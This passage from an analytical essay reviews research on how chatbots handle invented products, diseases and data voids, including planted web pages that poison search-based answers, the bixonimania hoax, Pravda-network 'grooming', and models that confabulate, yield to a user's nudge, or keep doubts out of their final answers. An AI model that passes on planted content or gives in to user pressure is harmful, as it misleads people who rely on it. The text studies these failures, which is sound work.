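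*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such a judge should call the passages sufficient if, taken together, they support a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the evidence sufficient. Given this definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

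However, a tool that withheld every insufficient set of passages would lose some good answers. Joren and colleagues found that when the passages were insufficient, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases, because they either knew the missing part or guessed well. Combining the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by a maximum of 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Their definition of sufficiency also deliberately allows the supported answer to be false, so for a question about the dose of Ulvexa, the test would pass a hoaxer's page that recommends one.

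Detectors are also hard to evaluate. A common shortcut counts a search as a miss if it didn't return the passage that the dataset's makers had marked as the source. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that 28% of these supposed misses contained the answer with the weakest search method they tried, and 72% did with the strongest. A detector that correctly lets such passages through is marked wrong. With the shortcut, a match score that never reads the documents appeared to be the best detector. Chandradevan and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding every passage that contained the answer.

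### What imperfect detectors achieve

A simple estimate shows what a detector of given quality might be worth. Qwen3-8B abstains on 15.2% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items with the usual passages and on 90.7% when the tool reports every miss. Suppose a detector fires on a share $r$ of these questions and the model treats the rest as usual. Expected abstention is then

$$15.2 + r\,(90.7 - 15.2)$$

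percent. Query performance prediction fired on 16% of the questions, which gives 27.3%, and the measured figure was 25.7%. On HotpotQA the same calculation fails. The detector fired on 37% of the questions there, and a straight line between 12.3% and 97.3% gives 43.8%, but the measured figure was again 25.7%.

The table gives the same comparison for four detectors. The expected figures are calculated from Chandradevan and colleagues' results, and all figures are percentages of unanswerable questions.

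| Detector | Natural Questions: fired | Expected abstention | Measured | HotpotQA: fired | Expected abstention | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query performance prediction | 16 | 27 | 26 | 37 | 44 | 26 |
| Relevance scoring, strict limit on false reports | 26 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 46 | 32 |
| Relevance scoring, looser limit | 46 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 64 | 45 |
| Model as judge | 61 | 61 | 54 | 71 | 73 | 57 |

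Every measured figure is below the estimate, and the gap is much wider on HotpotQA. The most likely reason is that a question counts as caught if the tool reported a miss on at least one search, but the agent can then reword its query and search again. If the detector fails to fire the second time, the agent receives five irrelevant passages and answers from them. When the tool reported every miss, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.15 searches per question on Natural Questions and 4.12 on HotpotQA, so an imperfect detector would have many more chances to fail on HotpotQA. The detectors may also have fired mainly on questions where the model would have abstained anyway, which would lower the measured figures too.

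Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the first explanation. It averaged about six searches per HotpotQA question, and query performance prediction fired at least once on 67% of the unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate rose only from 40.7% to 42.0%, but reached 80.3% when the tool reported every miss.

Chandradevan and colleagues weakened their perfect detector, measured the results at each level, and joined the points into a curve instead of using a straight line. The realistic detectors fell on or near that curve, and they conclude that for agents like Qwen3-8B, the detector limits performance more than the agent does. That seems right for Qwen3-8B, but a developer would have to measure a new curve for each agent and each kind of question.

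The gap on HotpotQA also suggests an improvement that they didn't test. Instead of judging each search separately, the tool could keep track of the whole question and require stronger evidence before returning passages after two or three reported misses. This would stop an agent from rewording its query until the tool returned passages. But it would also make each mistaken report more harmful, and mistaken reports are already common with the model acting as judge, the detector that catches the most misses. It reported a miss at least once on 28% of the Natural Questions items that the index could answer.

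## Whether models can tell that a thing does not exist

A language model working from memory can't look up a name like Ulvexa in an index. It learned from text, and people rarely write that a particular thing doesn't exist unless many others believe it does, as with the Loch Ness monster. Before Guerra and colleagues invented Ulvexa, nobody had reason to write that there was no such supplement. The model can infer that Ulvexa doesn't exist only from not recognizing the name.

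### When an unfamiliar name is good evidence

The strength of that inference depends on how many real things of the same kind the model would recognize. Call that share $r$, and suppose for simplicity that the model never recognizes an invented name. For a parent who starts out undecided,

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{unrecognized}) = \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

A model that knows all 50 US states has a coverage, $r$, of 1, so if it doesn't recognize "East Dakota", there is no such state. At 99% coverage, an unrecognized name has about a 1% chance of being real. At 60% coverage, which may be too high an estimate for children's supplements, the chance is 29%. The inference is sound when the model has learned a complete catalogue, but weak for shops, products and local events, which nobody lists in full.

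In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on two kinds of invented names. They made the first kind by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. They kept a new species name only if it was missing from a database of over 145,000 taxonomic records, and a new medicine name only if it was missing from a list of 250,000 drugs. For the second kind, they had language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and then searched the web for each name. Either check could let a real name through, because biologists have named well over a million species and a web search can miss a small bookstore.

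All 13 models accepted the invented species and medicines more often than the invented businesses, events and products. (This is clear from the paper's results table, although its discussion states the reverse.) So the models did worst in the fields where a program could most reliably check names against a list. One likely reason is that the swapped names consist entirely of real words in the right format, and a model can learn that format without learning which names exist. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research center HZI, notes that species names follow a rigid worldwide format, so even a new one looks right at a glance.

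Bang and colleagues also asked the models short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, which makes it possible to estimate how informative an abstention is. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how strongly an initially undecided person would believe that a business, event or product is real after the model abstains.

| Model | Declined questions about real things | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Belief after an abstention |
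|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 20% | 7% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 11% | 2% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 60% | 13% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 48% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 66% | 19% | 5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 91% | 76% | 4% |

The small Llama model rarely accepted an invented business, but it also declined most questions about real things, so its abstentions carried almost no information about whether a thing existed. GPT-4o accepted more inventions, but its abstentions were a strong warning that the thing might not exist.

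These beliefs are rough, because the Wikipedia questions asked for details, such as who played flute on a particular song, and a model may decline to answer those even when it can identify the song as real. The small Llama model declined only 23% of broader questions about better-known subjects, which would lower the 47% to about 20%. At the extreme, the Gemma models refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented, so a parent could not learn from a refusal whether Ulvexa exists.

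### Questions about existence and questions that assume it

Jung and Gonen built a much larger test, PhantomBench, from 17 collections of real names. It contains 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are medical, scientific and legal terms, and the rest are names of entities such as events, places and creative works.

The researchers invented terms by replacing about half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". They invented entities by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any name that appeared, in any of four styles of capitalization, in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two people rated samples for plausibility, and the invented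 terms did about as well as rare real ones. The invented entities sounded equally plausible but less specific.

Some questions asked directly whether the thing existed, while others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained. Any response that expressed doubt, asked for context or denied that the thing existed counted as an abstention, and everything else counted as a hallucination. Four people also judged 120 of the responses, and Gemini agreed with the other raters about as well as any one person did.

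Across six widely used open models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. The next table gives results for two of these models and for others, on samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,000 entities. All figures are percentages of responses that treated the invention as real.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Terms: place | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: meaning |
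|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

When asked directly whether invented terms existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for only 2.8% of them, but when asked for definitions, it explained 35.0%. Subtracting the first figure from the second shows that it explained at least 32% of the terms despite denying or doubting their existence when asked directly. For GPT-OSS, the same subtraction gives a minimum of about 51%. In these cases the model had enough information to warn that the term might not exist, but a question that assumed the term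 was real led it to give a definition instead.

This matters for the parent, who is more likely to ask "What dose of Ulvexa should I give?" than "Does Ulvexa exist?" A developer could have software first ask the model whether the product exists, and pass on the dosing question only if the answer is yes. For invented terms, this would cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate to 2.8% at most. But it would also block questions about any obscure real product the model failed to recognize, and it might help little with entities, where the model did equally badly on both kinds of question.

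Presupposition doesn't explain all of the pattern. "When did this term originate?" also assumes that the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for fewer than 1% of the invented terms, while it wrongly affirmed that 14% of them existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places narrow the range of possible answers, whereas a definition could take the form of many plausible sentences. Models also did worse when asked about a term's origin, its uses or its closest relatives, which fits this explanation. A request for the benefits of Ulvexa leaves more room for invention than a request for its dose.

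Some of the "meaning" errors may also be less serious than they sound. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model could reasonably take it to mean a skin reaction to the drug. An answer that did so without expressing doubt counted as a hallucination. This weakens the comparison for terms with an obvious literal meaning, though not for "entermolecule chemistry".

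Pressure from a user can affect a model much as a presupposing question does. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of several models using more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. After a subtle nudge from the user, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time, while Claude resisted best. The films and novels were real, so the audit tested how models handle false statements about familiar works.

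### Telling the invented from the merely rare

Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, both common ones and rare ones that appeared no more than 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates for rare concepts (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with rates for common ones (0.322).

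The researchers see this correlation as support for the test, because it lets them use invented names to predict how a model will handle rare real ones. It is less welcome to someone who wants to know whether a thing exists, because it suggests that many abstentions were responses to a name being rare, which is true of obscure real products as well as invented ones. The correlation shows only that the two abstention rates rose and fell together, not that they were equal.

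A model can also decline to give a detail in a way that implies the thing exists, for instance by saying that no particular date is associated with it. PhantomBench classes this as a type of abstention and found it most common for familiar real concepts, where it may be the right answer. If a model answered this way about Ulvexa, the parent would learn that the dose was unavailable but might still believe the product exists.

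Other abstentions contained false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts that were worth checking. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent, so about one abstention in six included a new error. The sample is small, but an ordinary "no results" page carries no risk of adding such errors.

### Larger, specialist and reasoning models

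Larger models were not consistently better at noticing invented terms in PhantomBench. Among the Qwen 3 models, the share of invented terms explained as real fell from 23% for the smallest model to 8% for the second largest, then rose to 14% for the largest. Llama 3's share roughly doubled, from 26% for the 8B version to 51% for the 70B version. A larger model recognizes more real things, which should help it notice invented ones, but it also has more related knowledge from which to build a plausible answer, which may offset that advantage.

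Specialist training didn't reliably help either. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model behind it. But BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart, 76% against 67%, and the legal model SaulLM did much worse, 90% against 64%. A hospital or law firm that chose a specialist model for its reliability could therefore end up with one that hallucinates more than the general model.

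The best evidence about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, comes from a broader test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, some have no known answer, and some depend on recent events, personal opinion or missing details. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight.

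In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them, reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of such training, where the models often invented the missing information. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The model that judged the responses was right 88% of the time when checked against people, which is accurate enough for averages but not for small differences.

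Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a series of open models saved at successive stages of training. Imitating good answers and learning from preferences mostly improved abstention. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives would predict. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the imitation stage.

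The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain explicitly. If a product showed users the doubts in the reasoning, some would probably be false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubts as abstentions, a larger share of the abstentions were on answerable questions. One of their models had learned to write "Wait" and question itself whatever the problem.

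The reasoning models tested in PhantomBench do poorly in the table above, but the benchmark has no direct before-and-after comparison for them. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS's error rate on the meaning of invented terms fell from 55% at the low setting to 41% at the medium one. That comparison includes only responses that reached a final answer, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space first. Both studies find that reasoning models often fail to abstain, but they differ on whether longer reasoning makes this worse.

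### What happens inside the model

Researchers have found a mechanism that could supply the warning an empty search result used to give. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small Gemma and Llama models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each active for a particular kind of content.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For every feature they then calculated

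$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where $f^{\text{unknown}}$ and $f^{\text{known}}$ are the shares of unknown and known entities for which the feature was active. A feature that was active for 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They looked for the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, so that it couldn't succeed by detecting only unfamiliar songs, say. They found one such feature for unknown entities and another for known ones.

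To test whether the features affected behavior, they changed them while the model was answering. If $x$ is the model's internal state at a given point and $d$ is the direction that corresponds to a feature, the intervention is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

with $\alpha$ setting its strength. In the smallest Gemma model, strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost all of 100 questions, and it could even make the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it caused the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

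The models had these features before chat training, so learning to predict text had already produced a signal of unfamiliarity. Chat training apparently connected that signal to refusals. But the signal doesn't distinguish an invented thing from a real one the model knows nothing about. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" entities were real entries in a database, and the same feature was active for made-up titles such as "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active for songs released after the models' training data ended. The feature detects that a name is unrecognized, but how strongly this suggests that the thing doesn't exist still depends on $r$ in the earlier formula.

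Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it lacks enough information are active by default. When a question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses them and the model answers. When the question is about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, nothing suppresses these features and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

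The same failure can happen without any intervention. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, familiarity may still switch off the default refusal and lead the model to guess. A hoaxer might exploit this by naming a supplement after a well-known brand plus an ordinary word, since the model would recognize more of that name than of "Ulvexa". HalluLens's results fit this idea: models more often accepted names made by swapping words between real ones. But those names also came from different subjects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

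Familiarity alone also can't explain why models deny that a term exists and then define it. The name is equally familiar in both questions, so something about the form of the question must matter too. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the account of Claude is incomplete.

### Tests of newer models

HalluLens, AbstentionBench and PhantomBench all tested models from 2025 or earlier. Tests from 2026 mostly measure related abilities.

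The closest test in a company's own reports is Anthropic's test of false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for that model and 76.0% and 56.7% for the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder since its previous reports, so these figures can't be compared with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, also has a section on false premises, but the September report on Mythos 5.1 does not.

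Mythos Preview did better when the missing item should have been in the prompt. When prompts referred to an absent attachment or an unfilled placeholder, it avoided inventing the contents 93.8% of the time, up from a previous best of 80.8%. The prompt is like a complete catalogue. The model has all of it and can establish that an attachment is missing, but it can't establish in the same way that a supplement doesn't exist.

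Newer models do not consistently abstain more often than older ones on factual questions they must answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June release, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. The questions in such tests have answers, so a model can score higher by learning more facts, but this does not help it recognize that a product doesn't exist.

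BullshitBench comes closer to testing this ability, using 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models judge whether each response clearly rejects the nonsense, partly challenges it or accepts it. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to push back on more than 70% of the questions. In May 2026, the test's creator, who publishes as petergpt, reported in *BullshitBench v2* that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 questions and partly challenged 39, leaving 27 that it accepted.

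Arena, a site that compares AI models, concludes from results for more than 80 models that detecting nonsense is a trainable skill and doesn't simply emerge from size or reasoning. The large differences between companies' models support this, although they don't show which part of the training was responsible. A nonsense question usually misuses real concepts, so a model can find the flaw by reasoning about them, but it can't work out by reasoning whether someone sells a supplement called Ulvexa.

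The evidence on invented names themselves is more limited. GPT-5-nano rejected made-up microbes, but it had been given "NA" as a suggested answer. ChatGPT denied that most of the things invented by Guerra and colleagues existed, but it had web search. Newer models are probably better than those tested in PhantomBench, but it is unclear by how much, especially when the question assumes the thing exists and the model has no search and no suggested way to decline.

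Researchers could test whether current models can tell that a thing does not exist by asking them PhantomBench's questions with newly generated names. A published list of names can enter later training data, and a model might then recognize those names as invented without being able to detect invented names in general. Bang and colleagues generate new names for each evaluation for this reason.

The test should also include equally obscure real things, taken from complete registers such as a country's list of licensed medicines. Half of the invented names could use familiar words and half unfamiliar ones, to test the explanation based on known-entity features. For each name, researchers would ask each model whether the thing exists and, in a separate conversation, ask a question that assumes it does, both with and without search. They would record "it doesn't exist" separately from "I don't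 know", since PhantomBench counts both as abstentions.

The most useful result would be the share of invented names that a model identifies as nonexistent when asked directly but describes when the question assumes they exist. If that share is near zero in current models, and they still recognize most of the obscure real medicines, then developers have largely fixed the problem that PhantomBench found. If it is still around 30%, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on invented terms, then a parent who asks about the dose of one of those medicines won't be warned that it doesn't exist, even though the model would give that warning if asked directly.

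## What models do when the only pages are unreliable or are warnings

A search for an invented name no longer comes back empty once someone publishes a page about it. If the hoaxer has put up a page on Ulvexa, a chatbot that searches for the name will find that page and have to judge whether it is reliable, which is harder than noticing that a search found nothing.

Ulvexa may be fictional, or someone may be selling capsules under that name that don't contain what the label promises. In the second case, "Ulvexa doesn't exist" would be false, and the parent needs to hear that no legitimate product has that name. Some whole categories have no legitimate products. People sell predictions of next week's lottery numbers, with websites, prices and customer reviews, but no honest version is possible because the draw is random. The question "Which lottery predictor is best?" matches many pages, so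 a check for missing words or weak matches won't reveal that it has no good answer.

Often the best clue is a page that should be there and isn't. The seller's page would exist whether Ulvexa was genuine or a hoax, so finding it tells the parent very little. Suppose that 95% of genuine supplements have at least one independent page, such as a regulator's entry or a pharmacist's review, and that 10% of hoaxes do. If an undecided parent finds only the seller's page, then

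$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{no independent page}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.05$$

If only 60% of genuine supplements have an independent page, the figure is 31%. A chatbot that only summarizes what it retrieved will leave out the clue that nobody else has written about the product, because that information isn't on the seller's page.

Counting pages is a poor substitute for checking who wrote them, because one person with a language model can publish dozens. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. AI-generated pages can still be accurate. The questions also weren't chosen to hit data voids, so the share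 could be quite different among pages that fill a void.

### One planted page

Guerra and colleagues tested how chatbots treat unreliable pages. They made up 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering Golebiewski and boyd's five kinds of data void, and published one page about each. The claims included that small aircraft are always red and that a hair tool cures headaches. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

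The planted content appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. The chatbot linked to the page in its text in 144 of them, used the content without a link in five, and only listed the page as a source in seven. None of the answers drew on the 15 pages that the researchers had left for search engines to find on their own. For the other 41 pages, the rate was 42%.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used the content, 40 (26.8%) included some warning, for example that the claim was unverified or that mainstream outlets hadn't confirmed it. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, passed on the invented content without expressing doubt. The 22% figure is probably a better measure of harm than the 31%, which also counts answers that cite the page while doubting it.

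The table breaks the results down by tone. The totals across the three chatbots are calculated from Guerra and colleagues' figures.

| Tone of question | Answers | Planted content appeared | Cited or used it | Of those, with a warning | Passed on without a warning, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 52 (31%) | 50 | 8 (16%) | 25% |
| Excited | 168 | 57 (34%) | 55 | 14 (25%) | 24% |
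| Skeptical | 168 | 47 (28%) | 44 | 18 (41%) | 15% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that skepticism gives little protection, and the third column supports this. Their analysis rules out any tone halving or doubling the odds that the content appears, compared with the average tone. For a claim with a 31% chance of appearing, halving the odds would lower that chance to about 18%. The last column is more encouraging. A skeptical question made a warning more likely, although a parent who is already suspicious needs one least, and the share of answers that passed the claim on without a warning fell from 25% to 15%. That drop is only 16 answers, several of them about the same claims, so its true size is uncertain.

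Adding phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions had the opposite effect, raising the share of answers that contained the page's content from 31% to 39%. Aslett and colleagues had similarly found that people who pasted a false headline into a search engine got worse results.

The three chatbots had similar overall rates, but their rates varied by site in different ways. Gemini repeated or listed 78% of the content on a long-established site and 14% of the content on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google. For ChatGPT the figures were 38% and 43%. Gemini may give more weight to a site's standing, although the old and new sites also differed in how search engines indexed them. A site's standing is a reasonable guide to most pages, but not when a hoaxer has access to a respectable site.

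Planted claims were most likely to appear in the chatbots' answers when they were attached to a recent event, and least likely when the question was conspiratorial. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, though they didn't test this. If so, the chatbots' caution depends on how a question sounds, and an ordinary one such as "Is Ulvexa safe for my child?" might not trigger it.

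All 56 claims were false, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings were informative. If chatbots also attach "unverified" to a quarter of their answers about genuine products from small firms, the word doesn't help the parent judge whether a product is genuine. The rates could also be higher in a real campaign, because a hoaxer could publish several pages that seem to confirm one another, and these might look more credible than a single page.

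The researchers took several steps to avoid harming anyone who came across the pages. Two of them drafted 90 ideas, and the others reviewed each for ethical and practical problems. They rejected an invented health regimen that might have hurt someone who followed it, and conspiracies that resembled existing ones about vaccines. The people and organizations on the pages were fictional, and the team checked the names against real ones. They didn't promote the pages, took them offline afterwards, and turned off the ChatGPT setting that allows training on conversations.

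These precautions limit what the results show about Ulvexa. The health pages avoided medical advice that a reader could act on, and a chatbot might be more careful with a page that recommends a dose for a child. However, the results showed no sign of extra care, since planted health claims did not appear reliably less often than the average for all five subjects.

### Whether a results page would have done better

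Guerra and colleagues' main experiment compared chatbot answers only with each other, so it doesn't test their argument that these answers hide warning signs that a page of search results would show. They also note that earlier studies had conflicting results about which of the two is safer.

The argument is most convincing for a results page full of fringe forums, and weaker for a single planted page that looks like an ordinary article. Someone who searched for red aircraft at a real air show would probably have seen that article among genuine reports about the show, which might have made it more believable. NPR's test compared search engines with chatbots and found that, by its own scoring, the search engines failed more often. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to run the same questions through a search engine while the planted pages were online, then show the saved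 results and the chatbots' answers to different groups of readers.

### Bixonimania

Guerra and colleagues wrote pages that looked genuine, whereas Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease and repeatedly admitted in the papers about it that it was made up. In early 2024, she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (studies posted online without peer review) about "bixonimania", a pinkness of the eyelids that they blamed on blue light from screens.

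The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports that a program detected the disease with 92% accuracy, and then says that "this entire paper is made up". It credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and thanks a colleague at The Starfleet Academy. It gives the wavelengths of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, a range that is mostly green, yellow and red. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals".

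Chatbots still presented the invented disease, bixonimania, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the team's questions named the disease, and others only described discolored eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that a chatbot given only the symptoms suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before bixonimania. Neither account gives the number of questions the team asked, so readers can't work out from them how often the chatbots failed.

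The first preprint went online on April 26, so chatbots that described the disease in April had at most a few days to find it. They may have relied on the blog posts, which Osmanovic Thunström says they picked up immediately.

Even a chatbot that used the preprints could have missed the admissions that they were made up. These appear in the body of the papers and in the notes at the end, while both abstracts describe bixonimania as a real disorder. Top-k retrieval could easily supply an abstract without the admissions, and the model would then have accurately summarized the text it received. Nobody has reported which passages the chatbots read, so this is only one possible explanation.

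People missed the admissions too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper about dark skin around the eyes, cited one of the preprints. According to Scientific American, a journal article described the disease as an emerging condition, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more inclined to treat it as real. Her interpretation is plausible, because a program that weighs sources by their standing would count a mention in a reviewed journal as good evidence, even though the journal's evidence in this case came from the hoax.

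The journal Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026. Nature published an article about the experiment on April 7. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second paper, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been online for 23 months. Several chatbots have since begun giving corrected answers.

The corrections don't prove that chatbots now judge sources better, because the sources have changed. Before 2024, a search for bixonimania would have found nothing. For the next two years, it could find the hoax and a paper that treated the disease as real, and now it finds mostly articles explaining that the disease is fake. A chatbot can now answer correctly by repeating what is on most of those pages. A fair test of its judgment needs a fake that nobody has exposed yet.

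### Gaps in information or deliberate flooding

Osmanovic Thunström and Guerra planted their pages, which raises the question of how often the bad pages that chatbots use come from people trying to manipulate the chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suspected "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that language models absorb them in training or find them in searches.

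Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested that theory on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five of their own about obscure claims found only in Pravda stories, and three about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 responses.

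Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from the ten narrow prompts. If the citations had been spread evenly across the prompts, the three well-known claims would have produced about eight of them. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cited Pravda because they could find little else, and that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of prompts.

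The pattern fits their explanation, but three prompts are a very small comparison group, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. The explanation also applies better to the citations than to the falsehoods, since only four of the 21 responses that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its responses, but had hardly any of the Pravda citations. Something else must account for most of those errors, possibly hallucination, which Alyukov and colleagues consider unlikely but don't rule out.

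Data voids and manipulation can also occur together. A propagandist who wants to be cited has good reason to choose a subject that nobody else covers, as Ulvexa's hoaxer did. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research in which hostile states seemed to be targeting data voids for this purpose. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, likewise describes Russia, China and Iran as exploiting these gaps. Alyukov and colleagues' results do, however, count against the idea that the sheer volume of propaganda has changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help to separate the explanations, since any false claim that still appeared would have to come from training.

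Of the 30 responses they found that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, about two-thirds cautioned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one response explicitly identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation, so readers of the others could have learned to doubt one claim while still trusting the site on other claims.

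Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass their warning banners on to chatbots. This is sensible but may not be enough, because a similar warning above irrelevant passages had almost no effect in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment.

### A student who found little information online

Scarce information can also lead a person to ask a chatbot. In November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old student in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant product sold as a supplement, he should take to get high. He told it that "There isn't much information online" and that he didn't want to take too much by accident, according to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), which draws on chat logs from his mother. ChatGPT refused and told him to consult a health professional. Nelson replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, then closed the tab.

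The lack of information might have suggested to him that nobody knew a safe amount, but he seems to have treated it as a gap that a chatbot could fill. A search engine can't fill it, so a searcher who finds little must keep looking or give up. A chatbot appears to offer a third option, which is most attractive when the search has gone badly.

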